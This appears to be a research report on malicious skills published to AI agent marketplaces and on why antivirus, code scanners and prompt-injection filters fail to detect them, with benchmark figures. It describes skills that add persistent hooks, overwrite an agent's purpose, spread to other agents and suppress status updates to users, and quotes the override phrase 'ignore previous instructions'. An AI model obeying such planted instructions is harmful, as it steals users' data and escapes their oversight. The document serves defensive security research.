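Two accounts published 569 (81%) of the 703 skills in Guo and colleagues' study. One cryptocurrency-theft campaign includes 247 skills, which target wallets, the recovery phrases that unlock them, or particular currencies. One account published 78% of the campaign's skills.

Some of this concentration arose because, once the researchers had identified a malicious account, they looked for everything else it had published, which turned up more skills from prolific attackers. Zhao and colleagues did not search this way, yet they found even greater concentration across all of ClawHub. Two accounts, hightower6eu with 354 skills and sakaen736jih with 198, published 88% of their 627 confirmed skills. In Liu and colleagues' dataset, which comes from different sites, the attacker who wrote the brand-impersonation template accounts for 54.1%.

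With so few publishers, the share of malicious skills in a marketplace depends heavily on whether one or two people are active there. Zhao and colleagues found about one malicious skill in 105. Without the two largest accounts, 75 malicious skills would remain, or about one in 870.

A few large accounts can skew the percentages for attack types just as easily. Of the 607 skills in Guo and colleagues' collection that use a fake prerequisite, as many as 569 could come from the two large accounts. In that case, only 38 of the other 134 skills would use one, or 28%, compared with 86% for the whole collection. The true share outside those accounts may be higher, but it can't be worked out from the overall percentage.

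*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 82 hidden malicious skills, all of which pair a harmless cover story with a concealed payload. Only 34 of them (41%) are malicious installers. The other main goal is credential theft, in which skills search the user's files for keys and cloud configuration and send what they find to the attacker. This mix is much less one-sided than Guo and colleagues', although the categories don't match exactly.

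A scanner's score on a collection like this can therefore depend mostly on whether it recognizes one or two templates. Guo and colleagues generated thousands of additional malicious skills for their benchmark because the real ones left most types of attack untested.

### Skills that change the agent's own settings

Guo and colleagues separate from the rest 12 skills that attack the agent instead of the computer it runs on. Five redirect the agent's goals, three override its instructions, two replace its role, one bypasses its safety rules and one manipulates the content of its answers. The researchers say these attacks have no counterpart in malicious software packages, because an ordinary package has no agent whose goals or identity it could change.

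One reported skill, project-init, uses the agent to persist after its first run, whereas traditional malware often has the operating system restart it. Its setup script edits Claude Code's settings file to add a hook, which is a command that the agent runs automatically at a set point, in this case the start of each session. The hook fetches and executes code that the attacker controls, even if the user never uses project-init again.

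Two others, moltbookagent and publish-dist, rewrite the agent's purpose. Their SKILL.md tells the agent it is an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent". A helper script then finds the sentence in the agent's prompt that states its purpose and replaces it with a commitment to serve a named person and advance something called Project Exodus. Other instructions tell the agent to collect the system prompts of other agents and spread the project to them.

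In these skills, a script plants malicious text, the reverse of a fake-prerequisite attack, in which text gets malicious code running. A code scanner that checks for stolen files or unfamiliar connections might find only a program that replaces one sentence with another. Snyk also found both skills and included them among its 76. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that moltbookagent takes "no malicious action per se", although it adds hidden characters to everything the agent sends and tries to defeat the agent's safety rules. All 76 triggered the malicious-code detector, so it evidently flags more than conventional malware.

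Another skill, autonomous-mobile-builder, has a "mandatory response policy" above the ordinary instructions in its SKILL.md. The policy forbids explanations and status updates and allows the agent only to run the listed commands. If the agent obeys, the user won't see commentary that might have revealed a problem.

Attacks on the agent itself are a minority in every collection, but their share is probably higher than 1.7%. The two dominant accounts also affect this percentage. If neither of them published any of the 12 skills, the share among all other publishers' skills would be 9%. In Liu and colleagues' dataset, 24 of 157 skills (15%) contained text that tried to override the agent's instructions, and several exploited the agent platform's own hooks and permission settings. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes five techniques that the company had seen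 in use, including skills that alter what an agent will do in later sessions.

### Victims and missed attacks

The audits count malicious skills rather than victims, and a single skill may have thousands of victims or none. Even an installed skill may do no harm if the agent refuses its instructions, and Snyk says it does not assume every malicious skill leads to a successful compromise.

Download counts do not show how many people lost data to malicious skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of skills, which Zenity Labs, a security research group, discovered on skills.sh. The attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, so some of those downloads may have been of harmless versions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that publishers can inflate download figures.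 They did see malicious skills with significant download counts before removal, so at least some people probably installed them.

The number of attacks the audits missed is also uncertain. ClawHub added automated scanning after the February reports, but Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group, still found five unblocked malicious skills there in an analysis covering February to May.

To estimate how many malicious skills they had missed, Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They judged 1.9% to be real attacks, which had escaped detection because they needed several sessions to unfold. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not activated during the 60-second test. If the 1.9% holds for all 4,130 candidates, they missed about 80 malicious skills, roughly half as many as they confirmed. That estimate excludes the other 94,093 skills in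 their sample, which matched none of the 14 patterns and which they never ran.

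## Why antivirus signatures and code scanners miss the instructions

Tools for catching malicious software already existed when malicious skills appeared on ClawHub. Antivirus engines check files of every kind, and code scanners check packages from registries such as PyPI and npm. Marketplaces and researchers have since used both on skills.

Antivirus tools and code scanners rely on file hashes, byte signatures, rules over source code, and classifiers trained on malicious packages. To see what each method can examine, suppose a skill has no scripts and its SKILL.md contains one harmful sentence, which tells the agent to send every edited document to an outside server as a backup.

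### File hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different string. A hash check computes this string and looks it up in a database of files that someone has already examined. If it finds a match, it returns the earlier verdict. Otherwise it reports no match.

ClawHub has run such a check on published skills since soon after the February reports. According to OpenClaw, the registry packs each skill into a ZIP file with publisher and version information, computes a SHA-256 hash of the whole bundle and looks up the hash on VirusTotal. If VirusTotal has no analysis of the bundle, ClawHub uploads it for a new scan, which includes a language-model review called Code Insight. ClawHub also rescans all active skills daily.

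The hash covers SKILL.md and any scripts, so it will match if someone has already identified this exact skill as malicious. Rewording one sentence changes the hash. Publishing an identical skill from another account should also change it, because the bundle includes the publisher's details.

Hashes that leave out such details can find many copies. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's history, and 100 remained after they removed files with matching hashes. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared file paths and contents to reduce the 703 skills collected by Guo and colleagues to 193. But someone has to recognize the first copy as malicious by another method before hashes can find the rest.

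Some checks never analyze new instruction files. VirusTotal (2026) offers software that runs its checks inside agents such as OpenClaw. The software can block only files whose exact hash VirusTotal has already flagged. It automatically uploads unknown programs for analysis, but not scripts, markdown or plain text.

### Byte signatures

A byte signature is a pattern of bytes that analysts have found in a family of malware and don't expect to see in harmless files. An antivirus engine stores these patterns, searches files for them, and reports the name of any family whose pattern it finds. Unlike a hash, a signature can still match after the malware's author has changed other parts of the program.

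The backup sentence is ordinary English. An antivirus engine could store it as a pattern, but the same request in other words wouldn't match, and a looser pattern would also match legitimate backup tools. OpenClaw acknowledges that a skill containing a malicious natural-language instruction "won't trigger a virus signature." Cisco, quoted by The Hacker News, also warns that traditional security tools have difficulty catching a prompt that is itself the instruction.

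Antivirus engines can miss even malware they recognize when a skill's instructions link to it, because the malware isn't in the package they scan. In February, VirusTotal analyzed a skill called Yahoo Finance, whose package contained almost no code and wasn't flagged by any engine. Its SKILL.md contained instructions for Windows users to download and run a program called openclaw-agent.exe, and directed Mac users to a script that fetched a different program. When VirusTotal checked the programs themselves, multiple engines flagged the Windows one and 16 flagged the Mac one, a variant of the password-stealing malware Atomic Stealer.

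### Rules over source code

A code rule describes an operation rather than a fixed series of bytes. For example, a rule might match any program that reads a stored password and passes it to a function that sends web requests. The scanner breaks the source code into function calls and other elements, compares them with its rules and lists its findings, usually with a line number and severity for each.

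GuardDog, Datadog's scanner for PyPI and npm packages, uses rules written for the code-search tool Semgrep. Bandit4Mal adds patterns for malicious code to Bandit, a security checker for Python. Microsoft's OSSGadget is a collection of tools for analyzing open-source packages.

A skill written only in English contains no function calls for a Python or JavaScript rule to match. Even when the skill includes a script, the rule may find only half of the attack. In Wang and colleagues' troubleshooting skill, a scanner that examines one file at a time might report the credentials path and the upload without connecting them.

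Developers can also write rules for text. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes four layers of checks on ClawHub. One compares code files with patterns for dangerous functions, another searches SKILL.md for five kinds of prompt injection, and the other two are a language-model assessment and VirusTotal. The text patterns work best when an attacker uses a recognizable phrase or command. In a skill called lost-bitcoin-10lil, the attacker asks the reader to run a downloaded program or paste a script from a web page into the terminal. Yang and colleagues point out that the text includes no command for a rule to match.

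### Classifiers trained on malicious packages

A classifier learns its own rules from examples. Its developers choose features to measure, such as which sensitive functions a package calls, and train a model on packages already labeled malicious or benign. Given the same features from a new package, the trained model outputs a label or a probability. MalGuard, built for PyPI, and SAP-DT, a decision tree for npm and PyPI packages, both work this way.

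Such classifiers do best when several suspicious operations appear together. A program may look up the name of the computer it runs on for many reasons, but it is more suspicious if it also converts the name to text and sends it over the web. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) reports that SAP-DT's detection rate rises from 3.2% for the lookup alone to 79.3% for the full sequence.

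In a skill, the agent can carry out some or all of that sequence with its own tools. It can open the user's document, prepare the request and send it, even if the folder contains no program that does this. A classifier that measures code therefore has little to distinguish a skill with the backup sentence from any other skill without scripts.

### What MalSkillBench contains

Guo and colleagues tested all these kinds of tools on MalSkillBench. Its 3,944 malicious skills consist of 3,214 they generated, the 703 they collected and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. Its 4,000 benign skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub.

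To generate the malicious skills, the researchers defined 108 types of attack, each a combination of an attack vector, a harmful behavior and a way of inserting the attack. They then produced several skills of each type in four steps:

1. They retrieved real examples of the behavior from a library of 3,026 malicious PyPI packages or 20,961 prompt-injection texts.
2. They chose a harmless skill from SkillsMP to use as a disguise.
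3. A version of the language model Qwen3.5-35B, modified so that it would not refuse, combined the two into a malicious skill.
4. An agent received a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose and ran the skill in an isolated container, while monitoring software recorded its network connections, file access and processes.

A skill passed if the run produced an expected sign of the attack, such as a connection to a particular address, or if a second language model gave at least 70% confidence that the attack had occurred. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed: 1,346 with code injection, 1,300 with prompt injection and 568 with mixed attacks. Two reviewers checked 300 of them and agreed with every label.

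This procedure provides good evidence that the code attacks work, but it has weaknesses as a test of scanners. One model wrote every generated skill, so the skills may share patterns of wording and structure that human attackers don't use. The test also covers attack types roughly evenly, regardless of how often each type occurs.

The labels for the prompt-injection skills are less certain than the others, because these skills usually leave no trace in the system records and their labels depend on the second model's judgment. The researchers counted injections that the agent refused as valid, but discarded those that had no effect on it. An injection obvious enough for the agent to refuse may also be easier for a scanner to find, so the benchmark may make scanners look better at finding prompt injection than they are.

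After removing duplicates from the collected skills, Yang and colleagues reviewed the remaining 193 and confirmed only 148 as malicious. They judged 19 benign and the other 26 risky or suspicious, without clear evidence of malicious intent.

VirusTotal raised few false alarms on the benign set partly because of how the researchers chose the skills. All 4,000 had passed ClawHub's security screening, which uses VirusTotal to decide which skills to block.

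### Results for antivirus and package scanners

Guo and colleagues report the following results on the full benchmark:

| Tool | Method | Recall | Benign skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 |
| GuardDog | Code rules | 15.4% | 49 |
| MalGuard | Trained classifier | 15.1% | 4 |
| Bandit4Mal | Code rules | 36.2% | 242 |
| OSSGadget | Static analysis | 97.3% | 3,587 |
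| SAP-DT | Trained classifier | 99.5% | 3,858 |

The first four tools rarely flag benign skills, but they miss most of the malicious ones. OSSGadget and SAP-DT flag nearly everything. OSSGadget's precision is 51.7%, barely above the 49.6% a tool would get by flagging every skill in the benchmark, so its alerts do little to distinguish malicious skills from benign ones.

Guo and colleagues attribute the poor results to the tools' design, since package scanners look for evidence in code and can't detect an attack in the instructions. This is only part of the explanation, because GuardDog and MalGuard also missed most of the generated skills that included a harmful script or code block. The benchmark contains 1,914 such skills, which use code injection or mixed attacks. GuardDog flagged 609 malicious skills in total, so even if all of them were among those 1,914, it would have missed 68% of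 the group. The same calculation for MalGuard gives 69%.

One likely reason is that the generator sometimes put malicious code in a code block inside SKILL.md, where a scanner built for Python files may not look. In the mixed attacks, the script depends on a file or other material that the agent prepares later. GuardDog and MalGuard also target package malware, which has different triggers.

### Static scanners made for skills

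Other scanners, such as Cisco's Skill Scanner, use fixed rules but were designed for skills, so they examine SKILL.md along with the scripts. Skill Scanner's static mode, which doesn't use a language model, follows data through shell and Python code and checks for suspicious combinations of behavior across files. On MalSkillBench, this mode found 35.6% of malicious skills and flagged 9.6% of benign ones (384).

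The scanner's recall was 46.9% on code injection, 72.0% on mixed attacks and 18.7% on prompt injection. As expected, it did poorly on prompt injection. Surprisingly, it did best on mixed attacks, which are divided between text and code. Guo and colleagues explain that many of these attacks leave an explicit chain of operations, such as downloading a file and then executing it. The scanner found 77.3% of the attacks that used this download-and-execute chain.

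The 72.0% applies only to the benchmark's narrow category of mixed attacks, which excludes cases like the PowerPoint skill with its backup script. So Cisco's result doesn't show that static rules can find most attacks in which innocent-looking text calls a harmful script.

Yang and colleagues tested four static scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets, two of which came from MalSkillBench:

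| Static scanner | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own moderation rules | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| skillscan-security | 85.1% | 50.4% |

The recall for skillscan-security excludes 53 malicious skills on which it failed to finish. Counting those as misses would lower it to 80%.

The researchers then examined why the scanners had missed skills, counting a skill once for each scanner that missed it. In 1,120 of the 1,935 misses (58%), the scanner had no rule that matched the malicious behavior. In another 482 (25%), the attack was in natural-language instructions that the rules couldn't interpret. In 310 (16%), the scanner reported the behavior but didn't rate it severe enough to block the skill.

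ClawHub's rules, which missed almost everything, account for more than half of the 1,120. If ClawHub is excluded, missing rules still cause 44% of the remaining misses, compared with 28% for natural-language instructions. For example, a skill called evilweather adds an attacker's SSH key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine. NVIDIA's scanner has a rule that catches this, but Cisco's doesn't.

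The share of misses due to natural language depends on which attacks the researchers include, and it is much larger when a dataset contains mostly instruction-based attacks. On one such dataset, OASB, Cisco's static mode found 7.5% of the malicious skills and NVIDIA's found 11.8%.

Stricter rules would catch more attacks but also reject more benign skills. For example, skillscan-security's rule for undeclared network access matched 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones. The scanner rates this finding as medium severity, which is too low to block a skill, and raising the rating would block nearly a third of the benign set. Yang and colleagues found that access to credentials or local data already causes about half of the scanner's false alarms they analyzed.

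Some rule-based tools flag benign skills more often than malicious ones. Wang and colleagues tested Nova-Proximity, which relies mainly on text patterns, on 100 malicious and 100 benign skills. It flagged 4 of the malicious skills and 25 of the benign ones. Another tool, Skill Security Scan, flagged 40 of the malicious skills and 50 of the benign ones. On MalSkillBench, it flagged 8.7% of malicious skills and 21% of benign ones.

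### Why VirusTotal does well on the collected skills

VirusTotal's recall is 21.6% on the whole benchmark but 87.9% on the 703 collected skills. Cisco's static mode does worse on the collected skills than on the whole benchmark, so testing only on real attacks would produce a quite different ranking of the tools.

The collected skills mostly deliver malware through a fake prerequisite, and VirusTotal's results vary sharply by behavior:

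| Behavior | Collected skills | VirusTotal's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Malware delivery | 609 | 99.3% |
| Credential theft | 33 | 9.1% |
| Data exfiltration | 18 | 16.7% |
| Privilege escalation | 15 | 6.7% |

The smaller categories contain too few skills for precise rates, since 9.1% of 33 is three skills. But VirusTotal clearly missed most of the skills outside malware delivery, finding only about 13 of 94.

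Duplicates may also inflate VirusTotal's 87.9% recall. It missed about 85 of the 703 skills. Its recall on the 193 distinct skills could be as low as 56% if those 85 were all different from one another, and would be higher if some were copies.

Guo and colleagues say that VirusTotal recognizes the programs, download chains and known malicious packages in the collected skills. But the Yahoo Finance skill, which used the same fake prerequisite as many skills in the collection, had no detections in February. Antivirus companies may have added signatures for these skills after the campaign became public, or the researchers may have counted verdicts from Code Insight, which had already identified 314 skills from the publisher hightower6eu as malicious by 2 February. Guo and colleagues list VirusTotal as a multi-engine scan and don't specify whether they counted Code Insight's verdicts.

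Under either explanation, the 99.3% measures how well VirusTotal recognizes campaigns it already had a chance to study. The researchers began their collection with public reports, which antivirus companies could also read. But public reports don't guarantee detection, since VirusTotal still missed 30 of the 33 credential-theft skills in the same collection. A better test would use VirusTotal's verdict on each skill from the day the skill was published.

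### Separating new malware from unread instructions

Antivirus signatures come from malware that analysts have already seen, and a language model had just written most of the skills in the benchmark. VirusTotal would probably have missed most of them even if every attack had been an ordinary malicious script, so its 21.6% doesn't measure how many attacks antivirus tools miss because they can't interpret instructions.

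By a rough calculation from the published figures, VirusTotal missed at least 88% of the generated skills whose attacks included malicious code. It flagged 851 malicious skills in the whole benchmark, including about 618 of the collected ones, which leaves about 233 of the other 3,241, or 7%. Even if all 233 were among the 1,914 generated skills with code injection or mixed attacks, VirusTotal would have found only 12% of that group.

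Malware delivery is a closer comparison because it appears in both the collected and generated skills. VirusTotal's recall for this behavior falls from 99% on known campaigns to less than 10% on the rest. Its recall across the benchmark is 73.3%, which is about 608 of 829 skills if none of the 27 test-suite samples belong to the category. About 605 of those hits were collected skills, so VirusTotal found only around 3 of the 220 generated ones. If all 27 test-suite samples do belong, it found at most about 23 of the 247 generated and test-suite skills.

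VirusTotal's recall for each attack vector would help separate the two causes, but Guo and colleagues break down results by vector only for Sentry's full scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's two modes. Even with VirusTotal's figures, a low score on prompt injection would do little to separate the causes if its score on new code were almost as low.

Cisco's static mode is more informative because its rules describe kinds of behavior and don't require an earlier copy of the malware. Its drop from 46.9% on code injection to 18.7% on prompt injection is better evidence that fixed rules have more trouble detecting instructions. But the two groups of skills differ in behavior as well as form, since 940 of the 1,300 generated prompt-injection skills use behaviors that only text can deliver. A fairer comparison would use only the nine behaviors that both text and code can deliver, so that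 the scanner had to find the same harm in each form.

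## Why prompt-injection filters miss the code, and why adding a code scanner does not close the gap

A prompt-injection filter is a text scanner that checks for an attacker's written instructions, which code scanners can't interpret. Guo and colleagues tested six of these filters on MalSkillBench, the benchmark they also used for code scanners. Three flagged nearly every skill, malicious or benign, and the other three missed more than 70% of the malicious ones.

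Developers mostly designed prompt-injection filters for applications in which a trusted person writes the instruction, such as "summarize this web page", and an outsider controls only the page. But with a skill, the outsider writes the instructions, and the user wants the agent to follow them.

### Classifiers trained on attack text

Prompt Guard 2 is a small language model that labels text "benign" or "malicious". According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page, the company trained it on a large corpus of known attacks. The model reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning each one.

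Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* counts text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override a model's existing instructions, whether or not the result would be harmful. The previous version also had an "injection" label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped that label because it found the objective "too broad to be useful".

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the narrower target suits a small classifier because explicit override attempts are repetitive and share recognizable patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions". On the researchers' private English test set, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks while flagging 1% of benign prompts. Its predecessor caught 21.2% at the same false-positive rate.

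A script that uploads a document isn't an attempt to override anything, so it falls outside this definition however harmful it is. Chennabasappa and colleagues use a separate tool, CodeShield, to check the code that an agent writes. In one of their examples, an agent copies an insecure database query from a popular web post. Prompt Guard 2 allows the post because it contains no injection, but CodeShield rejects the query.

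Llama Guard 3, also from Meta, is a classifier designed to recognize harmful content in chatbot conversations, such as help with a violent crime. An instruction to run a backup script contains no such content.

### A model that has to repeat a secret

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) detects injections by checking whether they distract a language model from a simple task. The detector prompts the model to repeat a random seven-character key and ignore the text that follows. The model should print the key if the text is an ordinary message. If the text contains an order to print a link, the model may print the link instead, and the missing key reveals the injection.

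The detector gives a detection model g an instruction s to repeat a key k, followed by the text x being checked. It flags x if the model's output does not contain the key, written k ∉ g(s ‖ x), where ‖ means that one text follows the other.

An ordinary language model often makes mistakes on this test, so Liu, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned theirs to be more easily led. The training alternates between two steps. One searches for injected text that would mislead the application's own model but still leave the key in the detector's output. The other adjusts the detection model to minimize

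−(average loss on contaminated text) + β × (average loss on clean text)

Here the loss measures how far the output is from the key, and β sets the relative weight of the clean examples. The term with the minus sign rewards the model for failing to repeat the key when the text contains an injection, and the other term rewards it for repeating the key when the text is clean.

Liu, Jia and colleagues tested the method on seven of the tasks they designed it for, including summarization, grammar correction and spam detection. The false-positive rate was close to zero, and the detector missed at most 7% of existing attacks. But the clean texts in these tests, such as text messages and sentences to correct, normally contain no commands for an AI agent. The researchers also assume that an attacker can change the data but not the application's instruction.

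### Measuring attention

When a language model produces its next token, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that a prompt injection shifts some heads' attention from the original instruction toward the injected one. They call this the distraction effect.

To find the heads that show it, they gave a model the instruction to say a random word, followed by 30 random sentences. They then repeated the test with "Ignore previous instruction and say ..." added to each sentence. They kept a head only if its average attention to the original instruction on normal text, minus four standard deviations, exceeded its average on attack text plus four standard deviations.

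For a new input, Attention Tracker averages the attention that the chosen heads pay to the instruction I:

FS = (1/|H|) × Σ Attn(I)

H is the set of chosen heads, and the sum adds up each head's attention to the instruction. The tool flags the input if this focus score, FS, falls below a threshold. Calculating the score needs no extra run of the model, but it requires identifying which part of the input is the trusted instruction and which is the data.

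Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested whether the method still works when an agent reads long, structured results from its tools. They measured the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign input, where 0.5 is chance. Across five models, this probability averaged 0.97 on a dataset of short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents doing tasks such as banking and office messaging. On Llama 3 8B, the focus scores for AgentDojo's benign and attack inputs largely overlapped.

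The AgentDojo test had only 51 samples, so 0.57 is a rough estimate. Attention Tracker did better on two other collections of attacks against agents, averaging 0.72 and 0.89. Its performance therefore seems to vary with the kind of input, and a good result on short prompts doesn't reliably carry over to other inputs.

### Running the agent with and without the user's task

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, examine what the agent is about to do. Suppose that a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains an order to email the user's password to a stranger. MELON makes the comparison in three steps:

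1. The agent receives the user's task and the web page as usual, and proposes its next tool call, such as sending an email.
2. In a parallel run, the same model receives the page with a neutral task in place of the user's. One version tells it to summarize the content and execute any instructions there.
3. MELON compares the proposed call with the calls from the parallel run. If two are sufficiently similar, it stops the agent before the call takes effect.

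MELON is based on the inference that a call made even without the user's task must have come from the page. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, it reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack on AgentDojo from 16.06% to 0.24%.

It also raised nine false alarms on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary user tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to a real security risk, because the user hasn't checked the instructions. That is reasonable for a web page, but using a skill normally means following instructions from an outside source.

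### Results on MalSkillBench

Guo and colleagues joined each SKILL.md with any accompanying scripts and gave the result to each tool as a single input. None of the five tools described above was built for that kind of input. The sixth tool, NeMo Guardrails, is NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language-model applications. Guo and colleagues classify it as a heuristic method.

| Tool | Recall | Benign skills flagged, of 4,000 | False-positive rate |
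|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 100.0% | 4,000 | 100.0% |
| DataSentinel | 99.7% | 3,979 | 99.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 96.0% | 3,478 | 87.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26.2% | 1,255 | 31.4% |
| MELON | 14.4% | 59 | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.9% | 6 | 0.2% |

A scanner is useful only if it flags malicious skills more often than benign ones. Attention Tracker flagged both at the same rate, and DataSentinel's two rates differed by 0.2 percentage points. MELON had the largest gap, about 13 points. Prompt Guard 2 flagged benign skills more often than malicious ones, so its alerts were slightly worse than random on this benchmark.

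### Why ordinary skills set the filters off

DataSentinel's training encourages the detection model to leave out its key when the text it reads contains an instruction, and benign skills contain many instructions. The model may well follow one of them, or start describing how it would, and fail to print the key.

Guo and colleagues explain this slightly differently, saying that these defenses react to long text with a lot of code. Length could contribute, because DataSentinel's training texts were much shorter than a typical skill. The benchmark results don't separate the two causes. Running DataSentinel on long technical documents that contain code but no commands could help separate them.

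With Attention Tracker, length is a more likely cause. The model's attention is split between a short trusted instruction and thousands of tokens of skill text, so the focus score may fall below the threshold regardless of the text's content. Guo and colleagues don't specify which instruction they paired with each skill.

A lower threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would help only if malicious skills tend to have lower focus scores than benign ones. The benchmark result doesn't show whether they do, because all 7,944 skills were flagged, and Kawasaki and Lee's AgentDojo result is a reason to doubt it. They got much better results by training a new classifier on the attention of all the heads. It reached 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on examples from AgentDojo, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on examples from other datasets.

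Prompt Guard 2's errors are harder to explain, because its definition should exclude most ordinary commands. The 512-token limit may explain some of them. The recommended maximum for the body of a SKILL.md is about 5,000 tokens, or ten segments. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a skill of that length would have a 9.6% chance of at least one. Reaching the observed 31% would take about 37 segments, or 19,000 tokens, so the model probably also makes more errors per segment on skills than on the prompts in Meta's test.

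Guo and colleagues don't say whether they split the skills. If they didn't, the model's input would have included only the opening lines of most skills and would usually have left out any script joined to the end.

This general type of classifier can also over-flag outside skills. Zhu and colleagues tested a different one, built on the DeBERTa model, on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, and it raised false alarms on 61.86% of them.

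### Why harmful steps get through

The backup instruction in the malicious PowerPoint skill contains no reference to earlier rules, claim of special authority or request for forbidden content. A filter that looks for those signs will probably let through both the instruction and the script it calls.

Llama Guard 3 and MELON have low recall partly because they miss many text-only attacks, as well as malicious code. MalSkillBench includes 1,300 generated skills in which the attack is entirely in the text. Llama Guard 3 flagged 508 malicious skills in the whole benchmark. Even if all 508 were among the 1,300, it would have missed 61% of the text-only attacks. By the same calculation, MELON missed at least 56%.

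Some of those misses happen because of what the tools look for. An attacker who wants an agent to put biased claims in its answers needs no banned content and no tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that evaded MELON on AgentDojo and found that 48 of them worked through the agent's written response, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON missed those 48 because it compares only tool calls.

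MELON's low false-positive rate on skills is odd, given its nine false alarms on AgentDojo. In a running agent, the parallel run would receive the skill's text along with an order to execute any instructions in it. The harmless step that packs an edited presentation should then produce a match as easily as the malicious backup. MELON flagged only 59 benign skills, which suggests that the test prompted few tool calls. Guo and colleagues say they used GPT-4o mini, but they don't specify the user tasks or the tools available to the model. The 14.4% is therefore weak evidence about how MELON would perform inside a working agent.

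Even there, it would have a blind spot for scripts, because it compares the commands that run them and not their contents.

### Training a filter on skills

A natural remedy is to train a classifier on skills instead of chatbot prompts. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a different benchmark with a similar name, tests this approach on 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills from 13 public sources.

The best of its classifiers counts words, gives more weight to words rare in the collection, and learns a boundary between malicious and benign skills. It had a macro-F1 score of 0.932 when the collection was split at random into training and test skills. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two classes.

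The score fell to 0.665 when the test skills came from sources outside the classifier's training data. The classifier still found 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. Much of what it had learned was probably the vocabulary of particular collections. A marketplace receives new skills from new authors every day, so the lower score better indicates how such a filter would perform there.

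### Why two separate verdicts are not enough

Text filters miss code and code scanners miss text, so running one of each would catch some attacks that either tool alone would miss. But any combination of separate verdicts is limited in what it can catch, even if both scanners are good at their own jobs.

A skill S = (M, C) consists of instructions M and scripts C. The text scanner produces a verdict t(M), and the code scanner produces c(C), each of which is either "flag" or "pass". A combining rule F turns the two verdicts into a final decision, F(t(M), c(C)). F can assign either decision to each of the four possible pairs of verdicts, so there are 16 possible rules. All 16 give the same decision to any two skills that have the same pair of verdicts.

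Suppose the texts of the presentation editor and the cloud backup service from earlier in the report both tell the agent to edit a presentation and then run finish.py on it. The "local" text offers editing on the user's own computer. The "cloud" text also offers to store a copy with the publisher, whom the user trusts. There are two versions of finish.py, one that saves a second copy in the same folder and one that uploads the file to the publisher's server. The code scanner flags uploads.

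| Text | Script | Text scanner | Code scanner | What the skill does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Copies | Pass | Pass | Benign: saves a spare copy |
| Local | Uploads | Pass | Flag | Malicious: sends the file away without the user's knowledge |
| Cloud | Copies | Pass | Pass | Harmless but faulty: never makes the promised cloud copy |
| Cloud | Uploads | Pass | Flag | Benign: makes the backup the user wanted |

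The secret upload and the honest backup get the same verdicts from the two scanners, so none of the 16 possible rules for combining those verdicts can separate them. For example, a rule that flags a skill if either scanner fires will block both skills, and a rule that requires both scanners to fire will allow both skills. A more lenient code scanner that passes uploads is worse, because all four skills then get identical verdicts.

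The scanners could tell these skills apart if the text scanner flagged the local text and passed the cloud text, and a skill was rejected only when both scanners flagged it. But a scanner that reads only the text has no basis for doing this, because the local text describes the more modest service and is harmless when paired with the copying script.

The argument requires that neither scanner has access to the skill's other half or its advertised purpose, which may not be true in practice. A code scanner that also receives the skill's description could flag uploads only when the description doesn't offer them. Its verdict would then depend on both M and C, so the argument would not apply.

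Sharing findings instead of verdicts would also avoid the problem. If the code scanner reported that finish.py uploads its input, and the text scanner reported that the description mentions no upload, a rule could compare the two findings. The pair would then effectively be one scanner that reads the whole skill. Numerical risk scores give a rule more detail than verdicts do, but they are less helpful than findings because a score for how suspicious the text looks doesn't show whether the description mentions an upload.

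The argument also does not show how much accuracy a pair of scanners would lose in practice. That depends on how many malicious skills get the same two verdicts as benign ones, and finding that number requires an experiment.

### The paired-scanner experiment

Guo and colleagues paired each of five package scanners with each of the six text tools, giving 30 pairs. They tried two rules for each pair, flagging a skill if either tool detected a problem and flagging it only if both did.

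The table gives results for three of the pairs. Guo and colleagues report the "either" figures for the pairs with DataSentinel and NeMo Guardrails. The remaining figures follow from the tools' individual results, because the share that both tools flag equals the sum of their individual shares minus the share that at least one flags.

| Pair | Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
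| SAP-DT and DataSentinel | Either | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SAP-DT and DataSentinel | Both | 99.2% | 95.9% |
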